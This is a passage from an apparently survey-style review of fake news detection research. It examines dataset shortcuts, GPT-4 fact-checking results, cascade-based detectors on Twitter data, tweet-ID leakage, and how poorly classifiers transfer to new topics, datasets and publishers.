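An ISOT article usually contains enough information for a person to investigate it, but a classifier can get the label right without doing so. LIAR offers no such shortcut, and many of its statements are too vague to check. These differences largely explain why classifiers given only the text score near 99% on ISOT but below 70% on LIAR. FEVER, which pairs its claims with evidence from Wikipedia, passed both checks for which it has results. FA-KES, a set of articles about the war in Syria, was the only dataset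 of longer texts to pass all three checks.

These checks don't test the labels. ISOT's labels describe outlets, but it passes the feasibility check because the annotators asked whether someone could judge the article, not whether anyone had done so.

### GPT-4 on the same datasets

Thibault and colleagues also ran GPT-4 on the datasets, once with a web search and once without. The results on some of the claim datasets were:

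| Dataset | F1 without search | F1 with search |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| MM-COVID | 86.5% | 85.6% |
| Check-COVID | 85.4% | 78.8% |
| FaVIQ | 80.7% | 81.5% |
| LIAR-New | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| HoVer | 61.7% | 68.8% |
| LIAR | 50.7% | 44.8% |
| IFND | 42.0% | 56.5% |
| PHEME | 33.4% | 34.3% |

Search helped considerably on IFND, HoVer and LIAR-New, but it lowered F1 by about six points on both LIAR and Check-COVID and made almost no difference on many other datasets. The gains were less widespread than one would expect, given that the annotators thought a search would make many more claims checkable.

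Across datasets, GPT-4-style prediction is easier where more of the items are feasible, with a correlation of 0.56. Within a dataset, feasibility does little to predict which items a system will get right. Thibault and colleagues suggest this is because a system may already have the answer from its training data, find a lucky search result, or guess the missing context correctly.

They also conclude that accuracy and F1, calculated only from the labels, are no longer good enough for judging models that write out an answer. Suppose a model treats the flat-earth claim as being about one senator, finds that senator's speeches and correctly reports that they contain no such statement. If the fact-checker had a different senator in mind, the answer counts as an error. Another model could guess the right label without any evidence and get full credit. Label-based scores would rank the second model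 higher, although the first would be more useful to a fact-checker.

### Proposed remedies

Thibault and colleagues want what they call Evaluation Quality Assurance to be a standard part of every paper on a new detector. Before comparing methods, researchers would check their test data for shortcuts and determine whether each method gets enough information to judge the items. A dataset might be suitable for a program that searches the web but useless for one that reads only the claim. If a quarter of the items are impossible to judge, a lead of two percentage points may be noise. To make these checks easier, they publicly released their tools and the collected datasets.

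They also recommend adding dates to datasets, since few include them, and suggest that authors' names or surrounding paragraphs could make vague claims checkable. Whenever the material will differ even slightly from the training data, they advise basing the verdict on outside evidence.

Verma's recommendations are narrower and apply to datasets built, like ISOT, from separate groups of publishers. Verma recommends reporting how well a classifier does with only the fields outside the text, with 1% or 2% of the training data, and on new topics or publishers, as well as how many test items also appear in the training data. Computing time is not much of an obstacle. Verma's whole set of tests on linear models took about 12 minutes on one processor, and the main DistilBERT tests took about half an hour on a laptop's graphics chip.

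Such tests can expose a shortcut, but removing it requires a corpus with true and false articles from the same publisher. Verma suggests collecting articles that an outlet later retracted or corrected and matching them with accurate ones on the same topic. House style would then not help a classifier tell them apart. But many retracted articles are honest mistakes, which the narrow definition of fake news excludes, and a classifier trained on them might learn little about deliberately invented stories.

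## Detecting false stories from how they spread: Twitter15, Twitter16 and FakeNewsNet

Someone who invents a story chooses every word of it and could imitate Reuters well enough to fool a classifier trained on ISOT. They have much less control over who shares the story, how fast, and through which chains of accounts. If people react differently to false stories than to true ones, a program could use these sharing patterns to detect false stories without analyzing their text. This might work even for claims like those in LIAR, whose text often contains too little information to judge them.

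Monti, Frasca and colleagues (2019), in *Fake News Detection on Social Media using Geometric Deep Learning*, also expect that sharing patterns will carry over between languages better than vocabulary does and that a single user usually can't control them. Rosenfeld, Szanto and Parkes (2020), in *A Kernel of Truth*, compare cascades to prediction markets, which combine many weak judgments into accurate forecasts. One person's decision to share a story reveals little about whether it is true, but a large cascade contains thousands of such decisions.

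### True and false cascades on Twitter

The best-known evidence on how true and false stories spread comes from *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018). The researchers had access to Twitter's full archive from 2006 to 2017. They searched for replies that linked to one of six fact-checking sites, then collected the tweet each reply answered and all its retweets. This gave them about 126,000 cascades, with 4.5 million tweets by about 3 million people. A story has several cascades if several people tweet it independently. The six sites agreed on 95% to 98% of the verdicts.

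They measured each cascade in four ways:

- Size: the number of users in it.
- Depth: the number of retweet steps from the original tweet to the most distant one.
- Maximum breadth: the largest number of users at any one depth.
- Structural virality: roughly the average distance between two users in the tree, which is low for a single broadcast and high for long chains.

False stories scored higher on all four measures. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people and 20 times as long to reach a depth of 10, and no true story went deeper than 10. The differences were largest for political news.

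Users who spread false stories had fewer followers on average, so the accounts involved do not explain why false stories were retweeted more. After controlling for the original poster's followers, activity and account age, people were still 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one. Vosoughi and colleagues removed automated accounts before the analysis, and putting them back did not change the main results. They suggest novelty as one reason, because false stories differed more than true ones from what users had seen in the previous 60 days, but they do not claim to have shown that novelty causes retweets.

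A cascade entered the data only if somebody had replied with a link to a fact-check, so the true stories are mostly disputed claims that turned out to be right, not ordinary news. Vosoughi and colleagues checked for this bias by having three students label a second sample of 13,240 cascades that no fact-checker had covered, and the results were nearly identical. However, an earlier study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook had found little difference in depth between true and false rumours, and more shares per rumour for the true ones. Vosoughi and colleagues consider that study too small and too early to settle the matter, but the pattern may also differ between platforms.

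### Comparing cascades of the same size

Large cascades tend to be deep and broad because a cascade can only gain a big audience by growing deep, broad or both, as Johan Ugander explains in Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news*. *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (Juul and Ugander, 2021) therefore compared true and false cascades of equal size, using the same Twitter data. According to Albert Orozco Camacho's slides on the paper, Juul and Ugander paired each true cascade with a randomly chosen false one of the same size and left out those without a match.

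The differences in shape almost disappeared. Juul and Ugander also matched cascades of videos, pictures, news and petitions, and those still differed, so matching does not automatically remove the differences. They concluded that true and false stories probably spread by much the same process, except that false ones are more infectious.

A small difference in infectiousness can have a large effect on the size of a cascade. Suppose each share of a true story prompts 0.5 further shares on average. The average cascade then has $1/(1-0.5) = 2$ posts. If a false story is 70% more infectious, each share prompts 0.85 further shares, and the average cascade has $1/(1-0.85) \approx 6.7$ posts.

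The finding that false stories reach more people therefore still holds, but a cascade's depth and breadth add little to a detector that already uses its size. Size is also least useful early in a story's spread, when every cascade is small.

Other differences between true and false stories may also remain when cascade size is held fixed. *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022) looks at individual retweets instead of whole cascades and finds such differences in retweet counts and response times. *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023) reports that in Chilean Twitter data, false content reached 3,000 users in two hours, compared with six hours for true content.

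### From average differences to predictions

An average difference between two groups may be too small to classify a single case. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested this on the data from Vosoughi and colleagues, using only cascades with at least 600 users. They removed all text, times and identities, and put all cascades of the same rumour in either the training data or the test data.

Their method, a graph kernel, gives each account a tag, combines it with the tags of neighbouring accounts, repeats this a few times, and counts the resulting patterns. A classifier then learns from the counts. The tag was either the number of people who retweeted directly from the account or the number of accounts it followed, grouped into broad bands.

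| Information given to the classifier | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16 |
| Size, depth and other summary measures | about 0.16 |
| Patterns in the cascade alone | 0.27 |
| How many accounts of each type, with no patterns | 0.68 |
| Account types and patterns together | 0.77 |

The F1 scores must refer to the true rumours, the rare class in this data. A program that labelled every rumour false would get an F1 score above 0.9 for the false class.

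The 0.77 supports Rosenfeld and colleagues' conclusion that the shape of a cascade is informative, but most of the score comes from the kinds of accounts involved. Counting the users in each band, without using any connections between them, already gives 0.68. The summary measures that differed clearly on average between true and false stories are almost useless for predicting whether an individual story is true.

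### Three datasets and their labels

Few researchers have had access to Twitter's full archive, so most have used smaller public datasets. Twitter15 and Twitter16 consist of tweets about stories from fact-checking websites, mixed with random tweets. They have four classes of nearly equal size: true rumour, false rumour, unverified rumour and non-rumour. Each tweet comes with its retweets and replies.

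According to *Jointly embedding the local and global relations of heterogeneous graph* (2019), a "true rumour" is a post that tells people another post is fake. *A Meta Path-based Approach for Rumor Detection on Social Media* (2023) gives a similar rule, under which a tweet is labelled "true" if it denies the story and "false" otherwise. Under this rule, a classifier can separate the two classes by distinguishing corrections from the rumours they correct, which is a different task from recognising a true news report.

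FakeNewsNet starts from articles instead of tweets. One part has political stories checked by PolitiFact, and the other has celebrity stories checked by GossipCop. Both include the tweets that shared the stories. The table gives the size of the version used in *Revisiting Fake News Detection* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024).

| Dataset | Items | Labels | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 1,490 tweets | four, nearly equal | 276,663 |
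| Twitter16 | 818 tweets | four, nearly equal | 173,487 |
| FakeNewsNet, PolitiFact | 597 articles | 282 real, 315 fake | 162,262 |
| FakeNewsNet, GossipCop | 8,763 articles | 6,764 real, 1,999 fake | 129,820 |

These datasets have hundreds of thousands of users, but all except GossipCop have fewer than 1,500 labelled items, few enough for a model with many adjustable weights to memorise easily.

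### A graph neural network on five accounts

Early systems for Twitter15 and Twitter16 compared whole trees with a kernel. Most later systems use a graph neural network, which learns its own patterns. The network gives each account a list of numbers and repeatedly updates them by mixing in the numbers of neighbouring accounts, a process called message passing.

Suppose account A tweets a story, B and C retweet it from A, and D and E retweet it from C. Each account has a single number for how new it is, from 0 for the oldest accounts to 1 for the newest: A has 0.2, B 0.4, C 0.8, D 1.0 and E 0.6. A simple rule for one round is to average an account's own number $x_v$ with the mean of its neighbours' numbers:

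$$h_v = \tfrac{1}{2}x_v + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{mean of } x_u \text{ over the neighbours } u \text{ of } v.$$

C's neighbours, A, D and E, have a mean value of 0.6, so C's new value is $0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7$. The table also shows the results if the same five accounts formed a star, with B, C, D and E all retweeting directly from A.

| Account | Start | After one round, tree | After one round, star |
|---|---|---|---|
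| A | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| E | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The tree and the star contain the same accounts but have different averages, so the result depends on the shape of the cascade. A final step turns the average $m$ into a score, using a function such as $1/(1+e^{-(10m-5)})$. The tree gets 0.73 and the star 0.38, so with a threshold of 0.5 the program flags only the tree.

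After one round, D's value depends on C, and after a second it also depends on A, through C. Real networks use dozens of numbers per account, and training sets the weights that this example fixes at one half, 10 and −5. Some designs treat the two directions of the tree separately. *Towards Propagation Uncertainty* (2021) describes BiGCN, which runs one network from the original tweet outwards and another from the last retweets back.

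### Monti and colleagues' detector

Monti and colleagues built one of the first graph networks for detecting false stories from how they spread. They took claims that Snopes, PolitiFact and BuzzFeed had judged clearly true or false and collected web pages that the fact-checkers had linked to. Annotators then decided whether each page supported or denied the claim. The data covers 1,129 pages, about 83% of them true, and 158,951 cascades from May 2013 to January 2018.

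Twitter does not record which earlier post a person retweeted from, so researchers had to estimate the paths. If a user followed people who had already shared the story, the researchers assumed the user got it from the one who had shared it most recently. Otherwise, they assumed it came from the earlier sharer with the most followers.

The network received each user's profile and activity, the follower connections, the text of the tweets, and an estimated tree of how they spread, with times. Its AUC was 0.927 when it had 24 hours of data on all of a page's cascades, about 141 on average, and 0.883 when it had only one cascade of at least six tweets. The single-cascade version did not use the text, because leaving it out raised performance by 4%. When given the text, the network had probably memorised the wording of tweets about fifteen popular pages, which accounted for a fifth of the cascades.

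User profiles and the "network and spreading" features mattered most, and together they gave an AUC near 0.90. But the "network and spreading" group includes follower counts and retweet times as well as the retweet tree, so the test cannot show how much the tree's shape contributed. Monti and colleagues also split the data by page, not by user, so the same people could appear in both training and test data. Users who mostly shared false stories formed a separate community from those who mostly shared true ones, which would help a model that learned to recognise their profiles.

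Longer observation raised the AUC, up to a point. With all of a page's cascades, the AUC passed 0.90 after about two hours and levelled off after about 15. With single cascades, it levelled off after about seven hours, when the cascades were on average 91% complete.

Monti and colleagues tested how well the model held up over time by training it on older stories and testing it on newer ones. Performance fell slightly after 180 days for whole pages, and by only 4% after 260 days for single cascades. The test windows for whole pages averaged only about 73 pages, of which perhaps 12 were fake, so a moderate decline could have gone unnoticed.

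All five researchers worked for Fabula AI, a British start-up that Twitter bought in June 2019. The purchase shows that Twitter took the approach seriously, but not how well it works on live posts.

### What the tweet ID gives away

In *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection*, Pelrine, Danovitch and Rabbany (2021) trained a random forest on only the first digits of tweet IDs, which show roughly when someone posted. On Twitter15, the first three digits gave an average F1 of 80.1 out of 100 over the four classes, where guessing would give about 25. F1 on non-rumours was 98.2, presumably because these random tweets came from a different period. On Twitter16, the classifier scored close to the best published model. Thibault and colleagues later reused the test and got similar results on both datasets.

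A model can benefit from this leak without seeing the ID. In Twitter15, the names "Clinton" and "Trump" appear only in unverified rumours and non-rumours, so a mention of either rules out two of the four classes. Twitter16 also has repeated tweets. One false tweet about Steve Jobs appears 12 times word for word and five more times with small changes, so a classifier can learn to label tweets containing "Steve" as false. A graph network could also infer the date from other data, such as retweet times or when accounts were opened.

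Pelrine and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT and eight other language models on text alone, without adjusting any settings for the task, and compared them with the best published systems. Most of those systems used data about the cascade or the users as well.

| Average F1 | Tweet ID digits | Best text-only model | Best published system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15, four classes | 80.1 | 83.5 | 91.0 |
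| Twitter16, four classes | near the best system | 84.8 | 92.4 |
| Twitter15, true or false only | not reported | 94.4 | 82.5 |
| Twitter16, true or false only | not reported | 95.7 | 75.9 |
| FakeNewsNet, PolitiFact | 77.3 | 88.5 | 92.8 |
| FakeNewsNet, GossipCop | 66.2 | 92.8 | 85.0 |

The complex systems scored about eight points higher than the text-only models on the four-class tasks, but 12 and 20 points lower when only true and false rumours remained. A high score on Twitter15 or Twitter16 is therefore poor evidence that a graph network has learned how false stories spread. These results do not show that text is the better signal, because the text-only models could also exploit dates and repeated tweets.

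Pelrine and colleagues suggest keeping the fake items, since these are usually harder to find, and replacing the real ones with new real tweets from the same weeks. The date would then no longer predict the label.

### Graphs that include the future

Many detectors for FakeNewsNet link two articles in a graph if the same people shared both, rather than building a separate tree for each story. The detector can then use the labels of known articles to classify new ones. Researchers usually build this graph from the whole dataset, including shares made after training would have ended.

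Kim and colleagues removed this advantage. They trained on the earliest 70% of articles, tested on the latest 20%, and built a separate graph for each period. The F1 of existing graph detectors fell by up to 8.6 points compared with the usual setting. The scores after the change were:

| F1, tested on later articles | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, article text only | 81.7 | 69.1 |
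| Monti and colleagues' network | 82.3 | 82.9 |
| Standard graph network | 83.0 | 84.7 |
| DAWN | 89.8 | 93.0 |

This is the strongest result in favour of using social data. Even under the stricter test, the graph networks beat BERT by about 14 points or more on celebrity news, although the simpler networks hardly beat it on politics. A text-only model reached 92.8 on GossipCop in the earlier comparison, but it read the tweets about each article, which include people's reactions, and it was not tested on later articles.

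DAWN, Kim and colleagues' own method, relies on how quickly people share articles. Most users in FakeNewsNet share either mostly real or mostly fake articles, especially those who share within minutes. DAWN therefore gives less weight to the links that late sharers create between articles.

In the GossipCop graph, 93% of the total link weight connects articles with the same label, compared with about 65% if links were random. For PolitiFact, the figures are 72% and about 50%. So these detectors rely mainly on who shares a story, much as publisher-level labels rely on its source. They have little information about a story that spreads among people who have shared nothing else in the data.

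### Early detection or accurate detection

A detector that waits for a large cascade has more evidence, but by then many people have seen the story. Rosenfeld and colleagues measured this trade-off by cutting cascades off at different times. After one hour, when the cascades had 17% of their eventual users, the method already did better than the summary measures did on complete cascades. After 24 hours its F1 was about 0.69, or 89% of its final value. Improvement then slowed, and at 72 hours F1 had reached only 92% of its final value.

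These figures leave out the usual case, a tweet that hardly anyone shares. Monti and colleagues' cascades averaged 2.8 tweets, and fewer than 4% reached the six-tweet minimum for their single-cascade test. Rosenfeld and colleagues' minimum was 600 users. Combining all the cascades of a story helps, but even then the network took about two hours to pass an AUC of 0.90. In the Chilean data, false content had reached 3,000 users by then.

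An early score could still help a platform choose what fact-checkers look at first.

### Coordinated accounts

The claim that cascades are hard to fake still rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. Monti and colleagues call it a conjecture. Rosenfeld and colleagues say that nobody could properly compare how easily attackers fool text-based and cascade-based detectors, because no available dataset had both text and complete cascades.

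An organised group with many accounts can control the beginning of a cascade, though one ordinary user cannot control a cascade. In the five-account example, replacing D and E with two of the oldest accounts, each with a value of 0, lowers the score from 0.73 to 0.24, so the program no longer flags the story. Such a group could also get a true story flagged by sharing it from suspicious-looking accounts. Truthy's developers were already looking for such groups in 2010.

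Vosoughi and colleagues found that bots did not cause the average difference in how true and false stories spread, but those bots were not trying to fool a detector, so the finding does not answer this objection. Large cascades are probably harder to manipulate, since an attacker would need to influence many genuine users. Early detection is easier to manipulate because a few accounts can make up most of a young cascade.

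### Deleted tweets and the end of free access

Researchers usually shared tweet IDs instead of the tweets themselves, because Twitter restricted republication. Anyone using a dataset had to download the tweets again, and could not retrieve those that users or Twitter had deleted. Platforms are more likely to remove false posts and suspend the accounts behind them, so the cascades of false stories probably have larger gaps, and a network might learn the pattern of deletions.

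The same dataset name can also refer to different data. Pelrine and colleagues retrieved 467,000 tweets for the PolitiFact part of FakeNewsNet and 1.25 million for GossipCop, while Kim and colleagues used about 255,000 and 516,000. Different selection rules may explain much of the gap, but scores from the two versions are not strictly comparable.

In February 2023 Twitter announced that it would end free access to its API, the interface through which programs download tweets, and later that year it closed its free academic programme. Pelrine and colleagues had proposed a repair for Twitter16 that relied on that programme to find old tweets from the right dates. The large archive behind the 2018 study is not a substitute, because researchers may use it only to check that study's results unless they negotiate separate permission.

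### New events and platforms

Researchers still use the old datasets because there is little new data. *Graph Representation Learning with Massive Unlabeled Data for Rumor Detection* (2025) describes methods based on cascade trees as confined to a few common datasets, such as Twitter15, Twitter16 and Weibo (from the Chinese platform of that name). It proposes first training graph networks on many unlabelled discussions, and reports that such general methods can outperform ones designed for rumours. *Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) still used PolitiFact and GossipCop as standard benchmarks for a detector that retrieves evidence.

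Tests on new material have given less impressive results than tests on random splits. *Towards Propagation-aware Representation Learning for Supervised Social Media Graph Analytics* (2025) trained the two strongest existing models for each task on one dataset, then continued training them on another. For rumours, both datasets came from Weibo. The paper concludes that these models transfer little of what they learn and perform poorly on unfamiliar data. Its own model benefited more from the first dataset, but this was a fairly easy test because every model also received labelled examples from the second, which a platform facing a new kind of rumour would not have at first.

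*Rumor Detection by Multi-task Suffix Learning based on Time-series Dual Sentiments* (2025) sets out harder tests for a model that follows the sentiment of a discussion over time. In one, the model trains on some PHEME events and is tested on others, including Ferguson and the Ebola rumour. In another, it trains on Twitter and is tested on Reddit. Two more tests use Twitter15 and Twitter16 as later or unfamiliar data, but these are weaker because the date predicts the label in those datasets.

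The graph networks described here would be especially hard to adapt from Twitter to Reddit. A Reddit discussion is a tree of replies, not retweets, and people mostly follow topics instead of each other. Follower connections and the number of accounts a user follows, which contributed much to the scores on Twitter, would have no close equivalent.

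## Classifiers tested on topics, publishers and platforms they had not seen

Unlike the graph networks, a text-only classifier can run on material from any platform, though it may not work well there. The ISOT models did little better than guessing on LIAR, but those two datasets have little in common. Other researchers have used more similar datasets, or changed only the topic or the publisher, which makes it easier to see why performance drops.

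### FakeNewsAMT and Celebrity

Pérez-Rosas, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) built two small datasets in very different ways for *Automatic Detection of Fake News*. For FakeNewsAMT, they collected 240 true stories from mainstream news sites, 40 on each of six topics, and cut each one to about five sentences. They paid Mechanical Turk workers to write a false version of each excerpt. The workers had to keep the names, imitate a journalist's style and avoid anything unrealistic. For example, one worker turned a report that Nintendo would sell its Switch console for $299 into an announcement of a $99 promotional price.

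For Celebrity, they collected 100 real and 100 fake articles from magazines and gossip sites, checking the claims on sites such as GossipCop. Each fake article is paired with a real one about the same person. In the first pairs, the real article often just denied the fake one, so the researchers looked for more varied real articles. For a false story about Jennifer Aniston fighting with her husband, they chose a true one about the couple enjoying dinner. The real articles in Celebrity average 709 words and the fake ones 399, so a classifier could use length as a shortcut. In FakeNewsAMT, the real and fake articles are almost equally long.

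The classifier was a linear support vector machine. Its features included TF-IDF values, punctuation, grammar, measures of readability, and counts from LIWC, a dictionary that sorts words into categories such as emotion and certainty. The table gives its accuracy; guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Trained on | Tested on | All features | Readability only | LIWC only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
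| FakeNewsAMT | FakeNewsAMT | 74% | 78% | 70% |
| FakeNewsAMT | Celebrity | 51% | 51% | 61% |
| Celebrity | Celebrity | 73% | 50% | 67% |
| Celebrity | FakeNewsAMT | 56% | 61% | 60% |

When it used all the features, the model trained on FakeNewsAMT labelled almost every Celebrity article real. Later papers use slightly higher figures. Gautam and Jerripothula (2020), in *SGG*, report that the linear support vector machine scored 52% when trained on FakeNewsAMT and tested on Celebrity, and 65% in the other direction. By then Celebrity had grown to 500 articles.

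Changing only the topic did no such damage. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues also trained the classifier on five of FakeNewsAMT's topics and tested it on the sixth. With all features, accuracy ranged from 75% to 85% and averaged 80%, higher than the 74% with the topics mixed. The pairing of articles may explain the increase. With mixed topics, the real Nintendo story can be in the training data while its fake twin is in the test data, and the words they share then point to the wrong label. When a whole topic is held out, the twins stay together. (Each topic has only 80 articles, so the individual figures are uncertain by about nine points.)

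The same kind of people wrote the fakes for all six topics, following the same instructions, whereas professional gossip writers wrote Celebrity's fakes. So the drop between the datasets probably has more to do with who wrote the fakes and how the researchers collected them than with the subject.

Gautam and Jerripothula's own detector illustrates how testing on unseen topics can fail to reveal that a classifier relies on a shortcut. They added scores from Grammarly, a commercial proofreading program, on the theory that people who spread fake news write badly. Accuracy on FakeNewsAMT rose to 95%, and on held-out topics it was between 94% and 100%, but the same detector scored only 56% on the Celebrity dataset.

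One of the Grammarly scores, for plagiarism, measures how much of a text already appears on the web. FakeNewsAMT's real excerpts came from news sites, while its fakes had never been published. In the paper's two sample articles, the real one has a plagiarism score of 90 and the fake one has 0. Gautam and Jerripothula did not test this score separately, but the Grammarly features alone reached 96% on FakeNewsAMT and only 63% on Celebrity, where both classes came from the web. A false story that dozens of sites had copied would also get a high plagiarism score, which would wrongly suggest that it was real. Holding out a topic could not expose this problem because the plagiarism score separated real from fake articles in every topic.

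Classifiers often perform worse on datasets they were not trained on. In *Cross-Domain Failures of Fake News Detection*, Janicka, Pszona and Wawer used four English corpora and found that performance fell by about 20% when they trained on one and tested on another. Hoy and Koulouri (2025), in *An Exploration of Features to Improve the Generalisability of Fake News Detection*, report that detectors struggle even on other datasets about the same subject, and attribute this to labels assigned by publisher. Such labels can only be part of the explanation, because FakeNewsAMT and Celebrity have a label for each article and the classifier still failed to transfer.

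### Nine datasets about COVID-19

In *Evaluating Generalizability of Fine-Tuned Models for Fake News Detection*, Suprem and Pu (2022) ran a much larger test in which the general subject stayed the same. They took a version of BERT already trained on tweets about the pandemic, fine-tuned it separately on each of nine COVID-19 datasets, and tested each resulting model on all nine. Each row below is a training set and each column is a test set. The figures are F1 scores, with bold for models tested on their own dataset.

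| Trained on | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cov_fn, tweets | **0.96** | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| B: k_title, article titles | 0.43 | **0.97** | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| C: coaid, news summaries | 0.51 | 0.56 | **0.97** | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| D: cq, tweets | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.48 | **0.54** | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
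| E: k_text, articles | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.59 | **0.98** | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| F: rumor, social posts | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.43 | **0.83** | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| G: c19_text, articles | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.48 | **0.98** | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| H: miscov, headlines | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.43 | **0.55** | 0.43 |
| I: c19_title, article titles | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.54 | **0.95** |

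The models average an F1 of 0.86 on their own datasets and 0.55 on the others. F1 depends on the share of fakes in the test data, so scores in the same column are easier to compare than scores in different columns. On the news summaries in C, F1 ranged from 0.20 to 0.84 depending on the training set.

Some of the best transfer was between closely related datasets. B and E contain titles and articles from the same source, and models trained on one and tested on the other scored 0.86 and 0.71. G and I also contain articles and titles from a single source, but the scores between them were only 0.62 and 0.43. Models trained on D or H did little better than guessing even on their own data, so their failures on other datasets are not evidence of how well models transfer.

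Suprem and Pu also tried leaving the language model unchanged and training only the final layer, which decides between fake and real. They suspected that full fine-tuning makes a model lose general knowledge about language. It did seem to lower some scores. For example, the model trained on dataset A scored 0.72 on dataset I with the language model unchanged and 0.57 after full fine-tuning. On average, however, full fine-tuning raised scores from 0.50 to 0.55 on unfamiliar datasets and from 0.78 to 0.86 on the models' own datasets.

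To explain why some transfers worked, they measured how much each new dataset overlapped with the training data:

1. The model turns every item into a list of numbers, so that items it treats as similar are close together.
2. For each training item, a program finds the nearest other training item and the nearest item in the new dataset.
3. The overlap is the share of training items that are closer to an item in the new dataset.

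The fully fine-tuned models scored higher where the overlap was larger. Measuring the overlap requires no labels, so a team could do it before trusting a classifier on new material.

Suprem and Pu then let the classifier reject items instead of labelling them. Their method, KMeans-Proxy, groups the training items into clusters and records the label at the centre of each. It rejects a new item if the item is far from the nearest centre or if the classifier's label differs from that centre's. With rejection allowed, the score of the model trained on C rose from 0.79 to 0.94 on the articles in G and from 0.55 to 0.68 on the social posts in F, but fell from 0.58 to 0.55 on E. Someone still has to check the rejected items, which are the unfamiliar ones a platform would most want help with.

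### Whether simpler models transfer better

Verma's linear model generalized better than DistilBERT to new topics in ISOT. Iceland (2023), in *How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors?*, reached a similar conclusion after comparing six transformers with six older algorithms on five datasets: ISOT, LIAR without its two middle grades, a Kaggle collection called "Fake News", FakeNewsNet and a set of COVID-19 news. All the models received only titles or short statements.

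When Iceland trained and tested the classifiers on the same dataset, the transformers were always the most accurate. On datasets they had not been trained on, most of their F1 scores were close to 50 out of 100. Two boosted-tree algorithms, AdaBoost and XGBoost, usually scored higher in these tests. AdaBoost never scored below 74.8 on FakeNewsNet or the COVID-19 set, whichever dataset it was trained on.

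That result looks much weaker once the base rate is taken into account. Iceland appears to have calculated F1 for true news instead of fake news. If a share $p$ of the items is true, a program that calls everything true has

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

About 75% of FakeNewsNet and 66% of the COVID-19 set is true, so a program that labelled every item true would get F1 scores of 86 and 80. AdaBoost's score of 74.8 is therefore no evidence that it recognised any fakes.

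AdaBoost probably did label most items true. It used at most 50 words, and when it was trained on ISOT, LIAR or the Kaggle collection, only 12% to 26% of the titles in the other two datasets contained any of those words, so all the remaining titles had to get the same label. Iceland noticed this too, but interpreted the high scores as a sign that the words were good indicators of fake news.

A further test, using only machine-written fake titles, supports the less flattering explanation. After training on the COVID-19 set, AdaBoost flagged just 17% of the titles. XGBoost flagged 87%, but it may have done so by calling nearly everything fake, which would also explain why it transferred extremely badly from that set to ordinary news. The comparison shows that transformers transfer badly, but not that boosted trees would catch more fakes on new material.

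The words that AdaBoost chose also show how easy the Kaggle collection is to classify. The first was "york", and a rule using that word alone classified about 80% of the training titles correctly, presumably because many of the real titles mention the *New York Times*.

### New publishers

Separating publishers removes this kind of clue from the test. When Zhou and colleagues did so, RoBERTa lost accuracy, and so did a logistic regression that used only titles, which fell from 77% to 67%. The problem therefore affects small models too.

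Bozarth and Budak (2020), in *Toward a Better Performance Evaluation Framework for Fake News Classification*, tested five published detectors on news sites they had not seen. They looked for the code behind 17 papers and obtained five programs they could use. They trained these on 90% of the news sites in a dataset, tested them on the other 10%, and repeated this ten times with different sites. They used two datasets, NELA and a collection of articles from 1,390 sites that people had shared in tweets about Donald Trump or Hillary Clinton before and just after the 2016 election.

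The largest loss Bozarth and Budak describe was for RDEL, the small neural network that the University College London team had built for the Fake News Challenge. On NELA, its AUC fell from 0.97 with a random split to 0.72 on new sites. They had already deleted about 4,100 names of news sites and related phrases from the articles, but other publishers' style habits remained, such as the *New York Times* referring to the president as "Mr."

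A detector that used only style and psychological word categories lost less: its AUC on the election articles fell from 0.80 to 0.73. The two detectors that used sharing patterns also changed little, which fits the earlier finding that who shares a story can be informative even when the text is not. These comparisons are limited because NELA has no data on sharing and the election articles were harder for text-based models in general. One of these models, BTC, had an AUC of 0.96 on NELA and 0.78 on the election articles with the same kind of random split. All the election articles were about the same two candidates, which left fewer differences in subject between real and fake sites.

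On sites they had not seen, all five detectors wrongly flagged articles from right-leaning credible sites more often than those from left-leaning ones. The difference was 40 percentage points for HOAX, which relies entirely on who shared each article and had the highest F1, 0.42. It was 10 points for the style-based detector, which had an F1 of 0.39. Four of the five also flagged articles from small credible sites more often than those from large ones.

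Bozarth and Budak suggest that the training data had too few left-leaning fake sites. They also mention the argument that some right-leaning outlets repeated claims from fake news sites. If so, some of these false alarms could be correct judgments about individual articles, but this cannot be checked with publisher-level labels. Either way, a platform that used HOAX to remove articles would treat left- and right-leaning outlets very differently.

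Judging a new outlet by many articles instead of one can reduce errors. Zhou and colleagues classified each unseen site by a vote over RoBERTa's labels for its articles. This method classified 85% of the sites correctly, compared with 69% for always choosing the more common label. It did worse on sites with fewer than 100 articles, which is a problem for newly founded sites. RoBERTa also made more of its mistakes on political news and did better on sports, where there is less reason to deceive.

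### Hiding the event from the classifier

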